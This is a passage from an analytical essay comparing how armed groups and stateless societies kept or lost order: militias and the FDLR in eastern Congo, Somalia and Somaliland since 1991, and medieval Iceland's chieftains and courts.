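| Ruler | Share of 615 episodes | Members from the village chief's ethnic group | Episodes in which households called the rule legitimate | Years with a tax administration |
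|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 93% | 75% | 47% |
| Regional militia | 19% | 29% | 20% | 68% |
| External group | 37% | 18–19% | 17% | 68% |
| Army unit | 26% | 18–19% | 69% | 16% |

He measured welfare by how many cattle households acquired, how many weddings the village celebrated (costly events where the groom's family pays a bride price) and how many people moved in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias than with no armed ruler, and 0.32 higher under army units. External groups brought no improvement. An earlier summary, *On the origins of the state* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2017), reported a benefit only from local militias, so the result for the army is newer and perhaps less secure.

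These figures might only mean that militias chose villages that were already doing well. The 2003 peace agreement allowed a better comparison, because it removed militias and the main external group from many villages at once for reasons of national politics. In that comparison, militia rule raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, and the external group's rule had no clear effect. Most of the difference came from villages without a militia, which had been worse off during the war and caught up once it ended. This suggests that militias probably helped villages by protecting them from other armed men.

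Sánchez de la Sierra explains the benefit by arguing that some armed actors care about the people they rule, but his own figures fit this only loosely. The benefit came mainly from regional militias, which households called legitimate in only 20% of episodes. Village militias had much closer ties to the population but made no significant difference. He suggests that they were too weak to protect anyone, and that outsiders had set up some of them. An armed group's strength may therefore matter as much as its concern for the people it rules.

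Having an administration is a poor sign that a group rules well. External groups ran tax offices as often as regional militias did, but without the same benefit, and army units rarely ran them. External groups carried out 60% of the 931 attacks on villages that people recalled, and 61% of those attacks involved deaths.

### What happened when the FDLR could no longer tax

The price booms cannot show whether armed groups are more restrained when they expect to keep their territory. A higher coltan price makes a mine more worth keeping, but it also attracts rivals who may take it. Testing the idea requires a case where a group suddenly expects to lose its villages but the villages themselves stay the same.

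Members of the army and militias that had carried out the 1994 genocide in Rwanda founded the FDLR, which had a reputation as one of the most brutal groups in Congo. From 2005 it settled in Basile, a remote chiefdom of about 3,100 square kilometres. In one part of Basile, village chiefs asked its leaders for protection, and the FDLR sent five or six fighters to each village, changing them every week. It collected poll taxes and tolls and held courts. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the FDLR took about $500 a year from each village in poll tax and about $83 through pillage.

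In March 2009, 22,000 Congolese and 8,000 United Nations soldiers began Kimia II, an operation against the FDLR, which had at most a few thousand fighters. The Congolese government launched it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile are unlikely to have caused it. By December, the FDLR had retreated into the nearby forest without a fight. The army was too thinly spread to guard the villages, and its soldiers often lived in distant barracks. Even this limited presence stopped the FDLR from taxing, because a tax collector has to come back regularly and in the open. The FDLR could still raid the villages at night, because a raid takes only half an hour.

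In an average year before the operation, the FDLR carried out raids for plunder on about 6% of the villages it had taxed. Afterwards it did so on about 27%, an increase of 350%. "They know they are not secure, thus there is nothing to save," one local man said of groups that loot before they leave.

The published version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025), followed some of the villages to 2022 and found that the rise lasted four or five years. Attacks by other armed groups did not increase. The chance that armed men would kidnap someone in a given village in a given year rose from 6% before the operation to 30% afterwards, mostly because raiders forced villagers to carry the loot. The chance of rape rose from 4% to 14%.

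After 2009, armed men took less from these households but used more violence. The average household's losses to taxes and theft fell by about $24 a year, from about $68. Army officers now collected informal taxes, but at a lower rate than the FDLR had. Violence grew because raiders who have half an hour to empty a house use far more force than a collector who will be back next month. Anyone who measured predation only by the wealth taken would miss this and conclude that the operation had helped.

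Henn and colleagues also estimated how long a group must expect to stay before taxing pays better than looting. An average raid brought in $5,465 and taxing a village brought in $1,490 a month, so the break-even point was 3.7 months. That figure depends heavily on the tax estimate, which changed a great deal between the draft and the published paper. The published figures imply that poll tax alone came to nearly $12,000 per village a year, more than twenty times the draft's $500. The draft's figures also imply roughly $1,400 per raid, so a group would have had to expect to stay nearly three more years for taxing to pay better. The FDLR had been in Basile since 2005, so it could have expected to stay that long too. The argument therefore holds with either set of numbers, but the 3.7-month estimate is unreliable.

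### Other explanations for the looting

Some of the FDLR's attacks may have been retaliation against villagers for siding with the army, but attacks that villagers described as punishment account for less than a fifth of the rise. Richer households were more likely to be attacked, while households with ties to the state, the village chief or other armed groups were not. Of 51 attacks that former FDLR members described to interviewers, 42 were for plunder.

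Poverty is harder to rule out. Kimia II cut off the FDLR's income and ended the group's hopes of staying at the same time, and the fighters mostly spoke of need. One called looting "the only mode of survival we had left". Henn and colleagues argue that a group that only needed money would have raided any village within reach, whereas raids increased only in villages the FDLR could no longer tax. But by 2011 the FDLR had lost 90% of its villages in Basile, so few were left to compare. The lost villages were also close to its forest camps, and former members and in-laws living in them told the group which houses were worth robbing.

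The FDLR's behavior before 2009 is perhaps more persuasive evidence for Olson's argument. While it protected the villages it taxed, it raided others further away and brought back their cattle and clothes. The fighters and their income were the same in both places, and the main difference was whether they expected to collect from the village again. The raids also mean that the calm inside FDLR territory came partly from harming people outside it.

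Before the operation, attacks were about half as common in FDLR villages as elsewhere, but it is unclear how calm these villages were. People considered the security they received effective in only 22% of them, compared with 38% of other villages. Villagers may also have been afraid of their guards, who could beat or jail anyone who did not pay. Remoteness may explain some of the low attack rate, since no car could reach any of these villages and most could be reached only on foot. But poor roads cannot explain why attacks jumped after 2009, because the roads had not changed.

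The result comes from 18 surveyed villages and a single armed group, which could hide in a nearby forest. A group with nowhere to retreat might have disbanded, and one with closer ties to the villagers might have spared them. The two sides were also unequal in strength. The army was strong enough to end the FDLR's rule but too weak to replace the protection the group had provided, and villagers might have been safer if the army had been either stronger or weaker.

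### Buying rebels off

The 2003 Sun City agreement also moved armed groups out of villages, but by offering their members posts in the army and the state. Within six years, government control of the affected villages rose from less than 10% to about half. The share of villages suffering violence fell from 30% to less than 10%, and Henn and colleagues found no increase in plunder.

The harm came later, as many new armed groups formed where there had been few before the agreement, and mutinies in the army became much more common. Henn and colleagues think people learned from the deal that taking up arms could win them a government job. One new group demanded national and provincial posts for "the sons and daughters of Uvira", a town in South Kivu. Laurent Nkunda, a former rebel, used networks inside the army to build the CNDP, a force of around 10,000 that became one of the strongest armed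 groups in the country.

This part of the evidence is weaker because the growth in the number of groups is a trend over time with no comparison region, and much else was happening in Congo after 2003. The agreement also came several years before Kimia II, at the end of a war, and dealt with different groups. Still, the explanation fits the commitment problem. The government could not credibly promise to refuse to bargain with the next group, nor could former rebels credibly promise to give up their private chains of command.

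### M23 since 2021

In March 2009, the CNDP made its own deal to join the army. Some of its former members mutinied in 2012, accusing the government of breaking the agreement. They named their movement M23 after the date of the agreement, 23 March. By late 2012, M23 ruled 5,200 square kilometres and had its own ministries. It suffered a defeat in 2013 but resumed fighting in November 2021 with Rwandan support.

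The Congolese government responded by handing much of the fighting to private contractors, Burundi's army and numerous Congolese militias now known as Wazalendo, or patriots (Center on International Cooperation, *Fighting Fire with Fire in Eastern Congo*, 2025). It also enlisted the FDLR, the group its soldiers had driven out of Basile in 2009.

M23 now controls Goma and Bukavu, the region's two largest cities. It has held the coltan mine at Rubaya since April 2024. UN experts cited by ÖNZ (2025), a German network concerned with Central Africa, estimated that M23 makes up to $800,000 a month from taxing coltan there. The group also charges residents, businesses, transporters and aid organisations fees, according to allAfrica's *How Rwanda's M23 Rebels Are Building a War Economy in DR Congo* (2026).

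The coltan boom of 2000 suggests that a group with such a mine would neglect administration elsewhere, but M23 has been building an administration. It may need one because a city's commerce is spread over thousands of shops and trucks, which it cannot tax from a roadblock outside a mine. M23 also wants more than money. allAfrica's *L'ONU décrit l'AFC/M23 comme un mouvement politico-militaire aux ambitions politiques* (2026) reported that in June 2026 UN experts described it as a political and military movement with long-term political ambitions. Offices and decrees strengthen a claim to rule, even where they cost more than they bring in.

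Steady taxation has not made Goma prosperous. The banks and the airport are closed, and a shop owner quoted in allAfrica's *How Rwanda-Backed M23 Rebels Finance Their War in DR Congo* (2026) called the economy "even worse than before". *Lubero : sous contrôle du M23*, published by the Congolese site mediacongo.net, reported that people in rural Lubero complained of exorbitant taxes and beatings under M23. War and the loss of banking would have hurt the economy whoever ruled, and complaints from a few places cannot show whether M23 treats people worse than its rivals do. But they suggest that an armed group can stay, tax and govern while leaving people very badly off.

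There is no sign yet of lasting order among the armed groups. M23 began an offensive in the highlands of South Kivu in November 2025, and by February 2026 violence there was at its worst since the conflict resumed. ACLED, which tracks political violence, attributes the course of the fighting there less to the national armies than to shifting alliances among smaller armed groups, which both sides depend on. A ceasefire between M23 and the government might therefore exclude many of the fighters.

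Ceasefire monitors began their first field mission in August 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Ceasefire monitors deploy in eastern Congo under Qatari peace deal* (2026). That month the government and M23 agreed on a roadmap for talks, but allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree On Roadmap for Peace* (2026) noted that the fighting had not ended. In late November, the government denounced what it called an attempt to set up parallel institutions in Goma. Alwihda Info's *RDC : Le gouvernement dénonce une tentative de partition institutionnelle à Goma* (2026) described an "ordinance" dated 24 November and attributed to M23 which, if genuine, means the group was still preparing to stay.

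## Somalia and Somaliland since 1991

Somalia lost its national government altogether, whereas eastern Congo kept one throughout its wars, even if it could not control the militias. In January 1991, rebel militias drove out Siad Barre, the dictator who had ruled Somalia since 1969, and no successor managed to govern the whole country. That May, one of the rebel movements declared an independent republic, Somaliland, in the northwest. The northwest and the south had the same clan system, the same leftover weapons and similar poverty. By 1997 the northwest had a working government, while the south still had none, even though outsiders had spent heavily on soldiers and peace conferences there.

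Barre's rule shaped what both places did next. He used the state to give land and water to his own clan, and foreign aid sustained his government until donors suspended much of that aid in 1988 and 1989 over his human rights abuses. Menkhaus (2018), in *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*, argues that Somalis drew two lessons. They learned that whichever clan held the state would use it against the others, which made people fear a government. They also learned that any new state would attract foreign money again, which made politicians want one.

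### A war that nobody won

The militias that had beaten Barre fought each other for the capital, Mogadishu, and for the south's farmland and ports. Their war in 1991 and 1992 wrecked most of the infrastructure, drove whole clans out of some areas and helped cause a famine. War and drought killed 300,000 people in the first year, by one estimate, and about a million people fled abroad. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh (2008) acknowledge in *Somalia after state collapse* that farmers in the river valleys suffered badly. Many were Bantu, a minority whom other Somalis often looked down on, and they lived on land that the warlords wanted.

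The United Nations sent troops, and fifteen faction leaders signed a peace accord in March 1993 under heavy foreign pressure but never respected it. The troops left in 1995, but war on the earlier scale did not return. Menkhaus calls the next eleven years a period of "not war not peace", with sporadic clashes and chronic insecurity but fewer deaths than in the civil war. Powell and colleagues think the factions fought less because there was no longer much prospect of a national government to capture. This explanation fits what happened when Kenya hosted talks on a new government from 2002, as faction leaders fought over towns and regions to secure a place in the talks.

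### How southerners kept order

Most disputes went to clan elders, who applied *xeer*, the customary law, which requires compensation instead of punishment. A murdered man's family typically receives 100 camels and a murdered woman's family 50, and a thief returns two animals for each one stolen. Every Somali belongs by birth to a group of relatives who share a great-grandfather. The group pays if the offender can't, so its members have a reason to restrain a violent cousin. They can also disown him, which leaves him without protection unless another group takes him in. If the elders of two clans can't agree on a case, they ask an elder from a third clan to decide it.

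This protected some people much better than others. Menkhaus notes that clans with little firepower are at a distinct disadvantage in Somalia. Revenge can also grow into a war between clans when there are too many killings to compensate or the elders can't agree on a payment.

The livestock trade gives some idea of how safe herders were. At Garissa, a Kenyan market where southern Somalis sell cattle, annual sales rose from under 25,000 animals in 1989 to more than 100,000 in 1998. Brokers guarantee that an animal isn't stolen and are liable if it is. Their fee was the same in 1998 as in 1988, although it should have risen if theft had become more common. In a 1998 survey of 84 traders, only 13% thought security was a bigger problem than in 1990, though the survey could not include traders whom robbers had put out of business. Herders could also move their wealth away from a greedy militia,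 while the river farmers could not. The difference between the two groups fits the prediction that rulers take less from people who can leave.

In the cities, order came to depend on businessmen. The UN mission had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in Mogadishu on salaries, rent, vehicles and construction, and some warlords put their share into ordinary companies, a change Menkhaus describes as "from warlord to landlord". Somalis abroad sent home money, eventually about $1.5 billion a year, which created customers for those companies. By 2000, a wealthy business class employed its own guards and owned property that a war could destroy. Telephone and transport companies also had to work across the country, so their owners needed partners in other clans.

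These people wanted order, "but not necessarily" a revived state, as Menkhaus (2006) put it in *Governance without Government in Somalia*. A government would tax and regulate them, and a rival clan might control it. Under the militias, local taxes seldom exceeded 5%, security cost about another 5% (more in Mogadishu), and there were hardly any customs duties. A new state might have made them richer, but they were already doing tolerably well and had little reason to take the risk. They did not object to all government. Some municipalities provided basic security and services, according to *State Failure, State-Building, and Prospects for a “Functional Failed State” in Somalia*.

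The currency shows another way rivals can stop exploiting something they share. After the central bank disappeared, Somalis kept using the old shilling notes. A Mogadishu faction leader and the authorities in the northeast had copies printed abroad, and each new batch lowered the value of all the notes. Powell and colleagues report that the 1,000-shilling note fell from about 12 cents in 1997 to 4 cents in late 2001, while a new note cost about 3 cents to print and import. The printing then slowed because people refused larger denominations and almost no profit was left. This required no agreement between the leaders, but by then holders of shillings had lost two-thirds of their money's dollar value.

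### Whether Somalis were better off stateless

*Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) compares 18 measures of welfare in the last five years of Barre's rule with their levels in 2000–2005. Fourteen improved, one stayed the same and two got worse. The eighteenth, income per person, also fell, but Leeson treats that result as unclear because the earlier figure included weapons production, heavy foreign aid and probably inflated factory reports.

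| Measure | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School and university enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
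| Income per person | $836 | $600 |

Living standards also changed elsewhere in Africa over those years, so Powell and colleagues ranked Somalia against 41 other sub-Saharan countries. A rank of 1 is best, and some of the earlier rankings include only the 36 to 41 countries that had data.

| Measure | Rank in 1985 | Rank in 1990 | Rank in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 30 | 37 | 17 |
| Life expectancy | 34 | 37 | 18 |
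| Infant mortality | 31 | 32 | 38 |
| Telephone lines | 33 | 29 | 8 |
| Measles immunisation | 19 | 38 | 42 |

The starting date matters a good deal. By 1990, the dictatorship was near its end and civil war had been under way in the north for two years. Somalia's immunisation ranking was already very poor that year and then got slightly worse, but measured from 1985 it fell from the middle to last place. Life expectancy and the death rate improved from either date, but many of the countries that Somalia overtook were losing years of life to AIDS, which spread much less in Somalia.

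The data are also poor. Leeson reports that infant mortality fell by about a quarter, to 115 deaths per 1,000 births. Powell and colleagues put it at 133 in 2005, with no improvement since 1990, while Eubank (2010), in *Peace-Building without External Assistance*, cites 224 for 2000. One of Leeson's fourteen improvements is a fall in the share of babies with low birth weight from 16% to 0.3%, which would be far below the rate in any rich country.

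Money sent from abroad contributed to Somalia's improvement. Leeson argues that the growth in remittances partly resulted from the state's collapse, because Barre had outlawed an important channel for sending money home. But many of the senders were abroad because the war had driven them out. Powell and colleagues point out that Somalia improved more on most measures than Nigeria, Senegal, Sudan and Uganda, which received similar or larger totals. However, all four have more people than Somalia, and Nigeria has more than ten times as many, so remittances per person were much lower there.

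Foreign aid made up a smaller share of the economy than it had under Barre, so the amount of aid cannot explain the gains. However, his government spent less than 1% of national income on economic and social services, and aid that went straight to clinics may have achieved more than aid that passed through his ministries.

The figures also combine the south with the northwest and northeast, which had some form of government. They cover only people who were alive and in the country in 2000–2005, leaving out the hundreds of thousands who had died and most of those who had fled. They end just before the violence returned in 2006, as both papers acknowledge.

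The evidence supports the limited claim that, ten years after a terrible war, many Somalis were living no worse among several armed groups than they had under an exceptionally predatory government. This is possible in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, where a ruler who is good at extracting wealth can leave his subjects worse off than bandits would. Leeson accepts that a government with limited powers might do better than none.

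### The Islamic courts and the Ethiopian invasion

Businessmen in Mogadishu had been paying for neighbourhood Islamic courts, which kept their own militias. In 2006, an alliance of these courts fought a group of US-backed clan militias. By June the alliance controlled the whole capital, and it soon spread across most of the south. According to Menkhaus, Mogadishu became safer than it had been for almost two decades, and armed clashes fell sharply across south-central Somalia. These improvements followed one coalition's victory over its rivals in the capital rather than a balance of power among them.

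That order lasted about six months. Hardliners in the alliance threatened Ethiopia, which invaded in December 2006 and drove out the courts' leaders. It brought in a transitional government that the Kenyan talks had produced two years earlier. The fighting that followed in 2007 and 2008 was the worst since 1991–92. Al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda-linked militia from the courts' radical wing, led the resistance and held most of the south by mid-2008. Nobody can know whether the courts would have stayed united or kept the peace with their neighbours without the invasion, but given the timing, the invasion almost certainly set off the new war.

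Al-Shabaab's rise also brought its enemies together. Politicians who had spent years fighting each other now faced exile if it won, and foreign governments offered them money and weapons to resist it. They ended up dividing power and revenue among themselves. Each of the four main clan-families got an equal number of seats in parliament, and the minorities together got half as many as one clan-family. Clan leaders controlled port revenues and other income in their own regions. About 22,000 African Union troops protected the arrangement.

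The bargain made open war between the leading politicians much rarer, though they still arranged assassinations and clashes between clans to weaken one another. Everyone else benefited far less. Menkhaus reports that commanders stole soldiers' pay and that unpaid soldiers robbed civilians or fought over profitable checkpoints. Armed incidents rose from between 80 and 230 a month in 2012–13 to between 234 and 316 a month in 2015. Al-Shabaab accounted for about a third of the violence, and clashes between clans for slightly more. Some politicians also made deals with al-Shabaab against their rivals, or paid it to leave them alone. Menkhaus thinks most politicians preferred a weak state because it brought in aid but couldn't enforce the law against them.

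### Two wars and two settlements in Somaliland

The northwest began with several advantages. The Somali National Movement, the local rebel group, had clearly won its war, and the northern militias that had fought against it accepted the result. Most of the movement's members came from the Isaaq, the region's largest clan. Phillips (2016), in *When less was more*, adds that armed groups had less to seize than in the south, because most wealth was livestock and Barre's bombing in 1988 had destroyed many of the buildings. Isaaq financiers had also kept control of the money they raised for the rebels, which helped prevent commanders from taking over local business the way militia leaders did in the south.

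None of this prevented war among the victors. The new government had almost no income, and many clans felt that the president's clan dominated it. Its attempt to collect heavy weapons in the town of Burao in early 1992 led to fighting that killed more than 300 people. It then tried to take over Berbera, the main port, from the Issa Musa, an Isaaq clan with little say in the government. The Issa Musa said they would accept a national force, but not "a special military force and rule designed for Berbera alone". They would not disarm first and trust the other clans to follow. The government lost the fighting over Berbera, which lasted five months and killed about 600 more people.

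Elders from clans outside the Isaaq helped mediate. A conference in October 1992 ended the fighting over Berbera, and a longer one at Borama, from January to May 1993, designed a new government. *Political Settlements and State Formation* (Phillips 2013) reports that nearly two-thirds of the 150 delegates voted the president out. They replaced him with Mohamed Egal, whose father was from the Issa Musa and whose mother was from the defeated president's clan. The delegates also agreed that the militias would disband and hand over their weapons, and they set up a house of clan elders alongside the ordinary parliament.

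Egal then made a bargain with the richest livestock merchants. They lent his government $6–7 million and provided food for its new army and police and for former militiamen. The government got control of Berbera, which was bringing in an estimated $10–15 million a year by 1995. In return, the merchants got a monopoly of the regional livestock trade and large profits from the launch of a new currency. Phillips calls this collusion, and smaller traders resented it. But Egal and the merchants would both have lost a great deal from further fighting, because he could not pay his soldiers without the port and they could not export animals through a war zone.

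Even so, war broke out again in November 1994. The former president's clan objected to its share of seats, and a related clan demanded control of Hargeisa airport and its revenue. The fighting spread to Burao and caused extensive destruction in both cities. Egal spent about $4.5 million re-equipping the army, which strained his budget. After a stalemate, and under pressure from elders and Somalilanders abroad, the two sides accepted another conference. It ran from October 1996 to February 1997 and gave the opposition more seats.

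This second settlement held, and politicians began competing through elections instead of fighting. In 2003 a presidential candidate won by about 80 votes out of nearly half a million, and the dispute over the result did not lead to violence. Clan leaders had learned from the two wars that no clan could dominate the rest, but many people died before they accepted it.

### Whether the lack of aid helped

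Eubank (2012), in *Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid*, argues that Somaliland's leaders compromised because they were short of money. Foreign governments did not recognise Somaliland, so they gave its government no aid. The median African country received about $47 per person a year at the time. At that rate, Somaliland's two million people would have brought its government roughly $94 million, more than six times the revenue from Berbera. A president with such an income could have done without the merchants and the Issa Musa, and perhaps kept fighting them. Ordinary people also had less reason to fear another Barre when the government depended on their taxes. Eubank compares this with medieval Europe, where rulers who needed taxes had to grant their subjects more say.

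But the shortage of money also helped to cause the first war, because the government attacked Berbera partly to get its revenue. Aid might have prevented that attack or paid for a larger one. Eubank worked from published accounts, without interviews, and acknowledges that nobody can know how Somaliland would have developed with aid. The region did receive some aid, an estimated $30–43 million in 2002, but charities and aid agencies spent it without passing it through the government.

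Tests of Eubank's hypothesis on other countries have produced conflicting results. *Taxation, foreign aid and political governance* (Asongu, 2014) used data from 53 African countries from 1996 to 2010 and rejected the hypothesis for the continent as a whole. *On Taxation, Political Accountability and Foreign Aid* (Asongu, 2015) covered the same number of countries over the same years and broadly confirmed it.

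Phillips puts more weight on the freedom that isolation gave Somalilanders. Foreigners contributed only about $100,000 to the Borama conference and almost nothing to the others, so they could not set a deadline or decide the form of government in advance. The delegates took months and chose a house of elders that few foreign advisers would have recommended. In the south, outsiders had sponsored at least 17 rounds of national talks by 2016. Foreign money gave faction leaders a reason to attend even when they intended to wreck the outcome.

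In a 2020 book, Phillips argued that Somalilanders keep the peace mainly because they fear a return to war and see themselves as different from the rest of Somalia. Abdi (2023), in *Sarah G. Phillips, When There Was No Aid*, objects that many Somalilanders are too young to remember Barre, and that clans he never persecuted have kept the peace too. Abdi also argues that Somaliland chose its isolation. In 1993 it told the United Nations not to send troops. A year later, when the head of the UN mission said he could send them without permission, Egal gave him 24 hours to leave the country.

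If Abdi is right, the absence of outsiders was partly a result of Somalilanders' ability to act together, and possibly also a cause of it. Both accounts can be true, because Somaliland's leaders wanted recognition but refused foreign soldiers.

Somaliland therefore shows that armed rivals of similar strength can make a lasting peace without foreign troops, mediators or much foreign money. Comparing it with the south does not show that outside help would have ruined that peace, because the south differed in too many other ways. The south had no clear victor in 1991, and its farmland, ports and capital were more valuable to seize. Puntland, an autonomous region in the northeast, worked closely with Ethiopia and the United States and still built a modest working government, with revenue from the port of Bosaso and one dominant clan in charge. Outside involvement also had mixed effects within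 the south. Ethiopia's invasion started a war, but Menkhaus credits aid and African Union troops with holding the later bargain together.

### Since 2018

The African Union troops were due to leave Somalia by 2020, and Menkhaus warned that the bargain might collapse without them. They stayed, under new missions that began in 2022 and 2025. In 2022, clan militias in central Somalia turned on al-Shabaab and joined a government offensive that recaptured a good deal of territory. Al-Shabaab took much of it back in 2025.

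Somaliland's peace broke down in the east, where many people had never accepted its independence. Las Anod is the main town of the Dhulbahante, a non-Isaaq clan, and Somaliland had taken it from Puntland in 2007. In February 2023, after security forces killed protesters there, the clan's elders announced that they wanted to be part of Somalia. Somaliland's army shelled the town for months, and the fighting drove more than 150,000 people from their homes. That August, Dhulbahante fighters and their allies overran the army's main bases nearby. The area has since become a member state of federal Somalia. The settlements of the 1990s gave the Isaaq clans strong reasons to stop fighting each other, but they offered the Dhulbahante much less and did not protect the people of Las Anod from Somaliland's own army.

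In the centre, elections continued to work. An opposition candidate won the presidency in November 2024, and the incumbent handed over power peacefully. In December 2025 Israel became the first member of the United Nations to recognise Somaliland, over Somalia's strong objections, and its foreign minister visited Hargeisa in January 2026. A Dubai company has run Berbera port since 2017. Foreign investment and recognition could give the government income that does not depend on local merchants and taxpayers. If Eubank is right, such income would weaken one of the main reasons Somaliland's leaders have had to compromise.

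## Medieval Iceland and the Nuer: order kept by the threat of revenge

Somali clans settled most killings by giving camels as compensation, but militias, aid money and foreign troops were also present, so it is hard to tell how much order compensation alone could have kept. Medieval Iceland and the Nuer before British rule come closer to a test of this. From about 930 to 1262, Iceland had laws and courts but no king, army or police. The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, did not even have courts. In both places, a man who killed someone mainly had to fear the dead man's relatives and whoever would help them.

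### How revenge can replace police

Someone who is injured, or the family of someone killed, presses a claim against the offender with the help of relatives or allies. A mediator or a court then names a payment that both sides can accept without looking weak. An offender who refuses to pay faces revenge or outlawry, and anyone may kill an outlaw without owing compensation.

Suppose a man would gain the equivalent of 10 cows by seizing his neighbour's pasture, and the customary penalty is 40 cows. The penalty deters him if he thinks the chance of having to pay is above 25%. A victim with many armed cousins can easily make it that high. A widow without sons might have only a 10% chance of collecting, so her claim is worth about 4 cows, which is too little to deter him.

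She does better if she can sell the claim. A powerful neighbour with an 80% chance of collecting would expect to get 32 cows from it, so he could pay her 15 and still expect a good profit. The man who took her pasture would then face an expected loss of 32 cows instead of 4.

Collective liability also gives relatives a reason to restrain a violent cousin, as it does among Somalis. If twenty relatives share a penalty of forty cows, each loses two when one of them kills somebody. But the same rule makes them all targets for revenge, so after a killing they may prefer to fight alongside the killer. All of this assumes that people mind losing cattle or relatives, and AI agents may not respond to sanctions in the same way.

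### Iceland's chieftains and courts

In 930 the settlers of Iceland, most of them from Norway, founded a yearly national assembly called the Althing. Chieftains controlled lawmaking and appointed the judges. There were 36 chieftaincies at first and 39 after about 965. A chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, lend, share or leave to an heir. It came with followers but no territory. Every farmer had to follow a chieftain, but he could choose which one and change once a year, so neighbours often followed different chieftains. The economist David Friedman argued in a 1979 article that chieftains therefore had to compete for followers by offering protection and help in lawsuits.

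The courts changed when they failed to contain feuds. At first, the assembly nearest the scene of a killing heard the case, which put plaintiffs from elsewhere at a disadvantage. Around 965, after men burned a farmer in his house and the attempt to prosecute them led to a battle, the Icelanders set up four regional courts at the Althing. Six dissenting judges could block a verdict in these courts, so around 1005 the Icelanders added a Fifth Court that decided by majority.

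A plaintiff who won his case still had to enforce the verdict himself, with his own supporters. A defendant who refused to pay became an outlaw, and anyone who sheltered him also broke the law. Friedman thought this made defiance risky even for powerful men, because refusing one verdict could turn many people against them. He also stressed that victims could transfer their claims, which gave rich men a reason to pursue a poor man's case.

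People sometimes had to give up a lot for a chieftain's help, though. In *Eyrbyggja saga*, an old farmer whose slaves have been killed gives a chieftain valuable woodland to prosecute the case. Deals like this protected people who could not protect themselves, but also made chieftains richer.

One dispute shows how much depended on force. In 1120 the chieftain Thorgils Oddason maimed the hand of another chieftain, Haflidi Masson, at the Althing, and a court outlawed him. Thorgils returned the next summer with several hundred armed men, but Haflidi had more. Priests and other chieftains persuaded the two to settle, and Thorgils paid an enormous sum that Haflidi named. Thorgils had not yielded to the court's verdict alone, but he paid when he faced a larger force and respected outsiders gave him an honourable way to give in.

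### How violent Iceland was

Friedman's best-known figure comes from Iceland's worst years, 1208 to 1260, when about 350 people died in battle or by execution. If the population was 70,000, that is about 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, close to the American murder rate when he was writing. If it was 40,000, which is also possible, the rate is about 17. Both rates leave out ordinary killings, so the true rate was higher. English court records from the same century imply about 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year. Iceland during its civil war may therefore have been no deadlier than a kingdom at peace, but the comparison is loose.

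Nobody can make even this rough calculation for the earlier centuries. Much of our knowledge of them comes from sagas written about two hundred years after the events. The saga writers preferred feuds that got out of hand, because a quarrel that ended in a quick payment made a poor story, and they had little interest in what happened to slaves and labourers. Political writers who want to do without the state have nevertheless taken Iceland as a model. Gogłoza criticises their use of it in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*.

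Still, for more than two and a half centuries there is no record of fighting on the scale of the 1230s and 1240s. That is reasonable evidence that Icelanders could keep feuds from growing into wars while power was widely spread. It is much weaker evidence of how often they killed each other in small quarrels.

### From 39 chieftaincies to six families

A man could legally own several chieftaincies. During the twelfth century, a few families collected them by purchase, inheritance and gift, and by about 1220 six families held nearly all of them. A count from around 1100 found about 4,560 farmers who paid assembly dues. That averages 117 for each of the 39 chieftaincies, or 760 for each of the six families.

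Farmers kept their legal right to change chieftain, but it was no longer much use to them. To switch, a farmer in a district where one family held every chieftaincy would have had to follow a chieftain several days' ride away, who could not protect him from the lord next door. Farmers could not found a new chieftaincy either, because the law fixed the number. The chieftains they had once chosen became lords of territories who demanded men and supplies for their wars.

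The concentration of power also weakened the courts. When there were 39 chieftaincies, a chieftain who defied a verdict might have faced opposition from thirty others. Once there were six great families, two or three together could defy any verdict, and few outsiders were strong enough to mediate.

Open war began in the 1220s. Around a hundred men died in the battle of Haugsnes in 1246. In 1253 attackers burned the farm of the chieftain Gizur Thorvaldsson, killing about 25 people, including his wife and sons. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway, promising him taxes in return for peace and regular shipping. Power passed from many equals to a few powerful families and then to a single ruler, much as it concentrates in Papazyan's model, though Iceland's last step depended on a king from outside.

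### Why power became concentrated

One explanation is the church tithe, a yearly 1% property tax that Iceland introduced in 1097. A quarter of the money went to church upkeep and another quarter to priests. Most churches stood on private farms, whose owners managed both shares. Owners could also exempt land from the tithe by putting it in the church's name, and still run it themselves. Many of these owners were chieftains, who now had an income they would keep even if their followers left. The Oddaverjar, one of the six families, lived at Oddi, which was among the richest church farms in the country.

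The timing fits fairly well, because single families came to dominate whole districts in the decades after 1097. But a family with a rich farm would have had an advantage even without a tithe, and the historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson has argued that chieftaincies were already merging before the tithe was introduced. A better test would be whether power became concentrated sooner in districts where churches had more property.

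Royal interference came too late to explain the concentration of power. King Hákon made the writer and chieftain Snorri Sturluson his retainer around 1220, when the six families already held nearly everything. Hákon later backed one chieftain after another, and in 1241 Gizur had Snorri killed, citing the king's orders. The king probably made the wars worse, since a chieftain with royal backing had less need to compromise with his neighbours. He also gave exhausted Icelanders a ruler to submit to. With 39 independent chieftains, he would have found it much harder to find one who could bring the country under his rule.

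Chieftaincies changed hands through purchase and inheritance, but this alone does not explain why they ended up with so few owners. When a family sold its chieftaincy or died out, there was one fewer owner, and nobody could found a new chieftaincy to make up the loss. Under that rule, the number of owners would fall even by chance. The most likely explanation combines this rule with the tithe, which gave some families the money to buy chieftaincies and made it easier to keep them without pleasing their followers. Iceland is a single case, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

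### How the Nuer settled a killing

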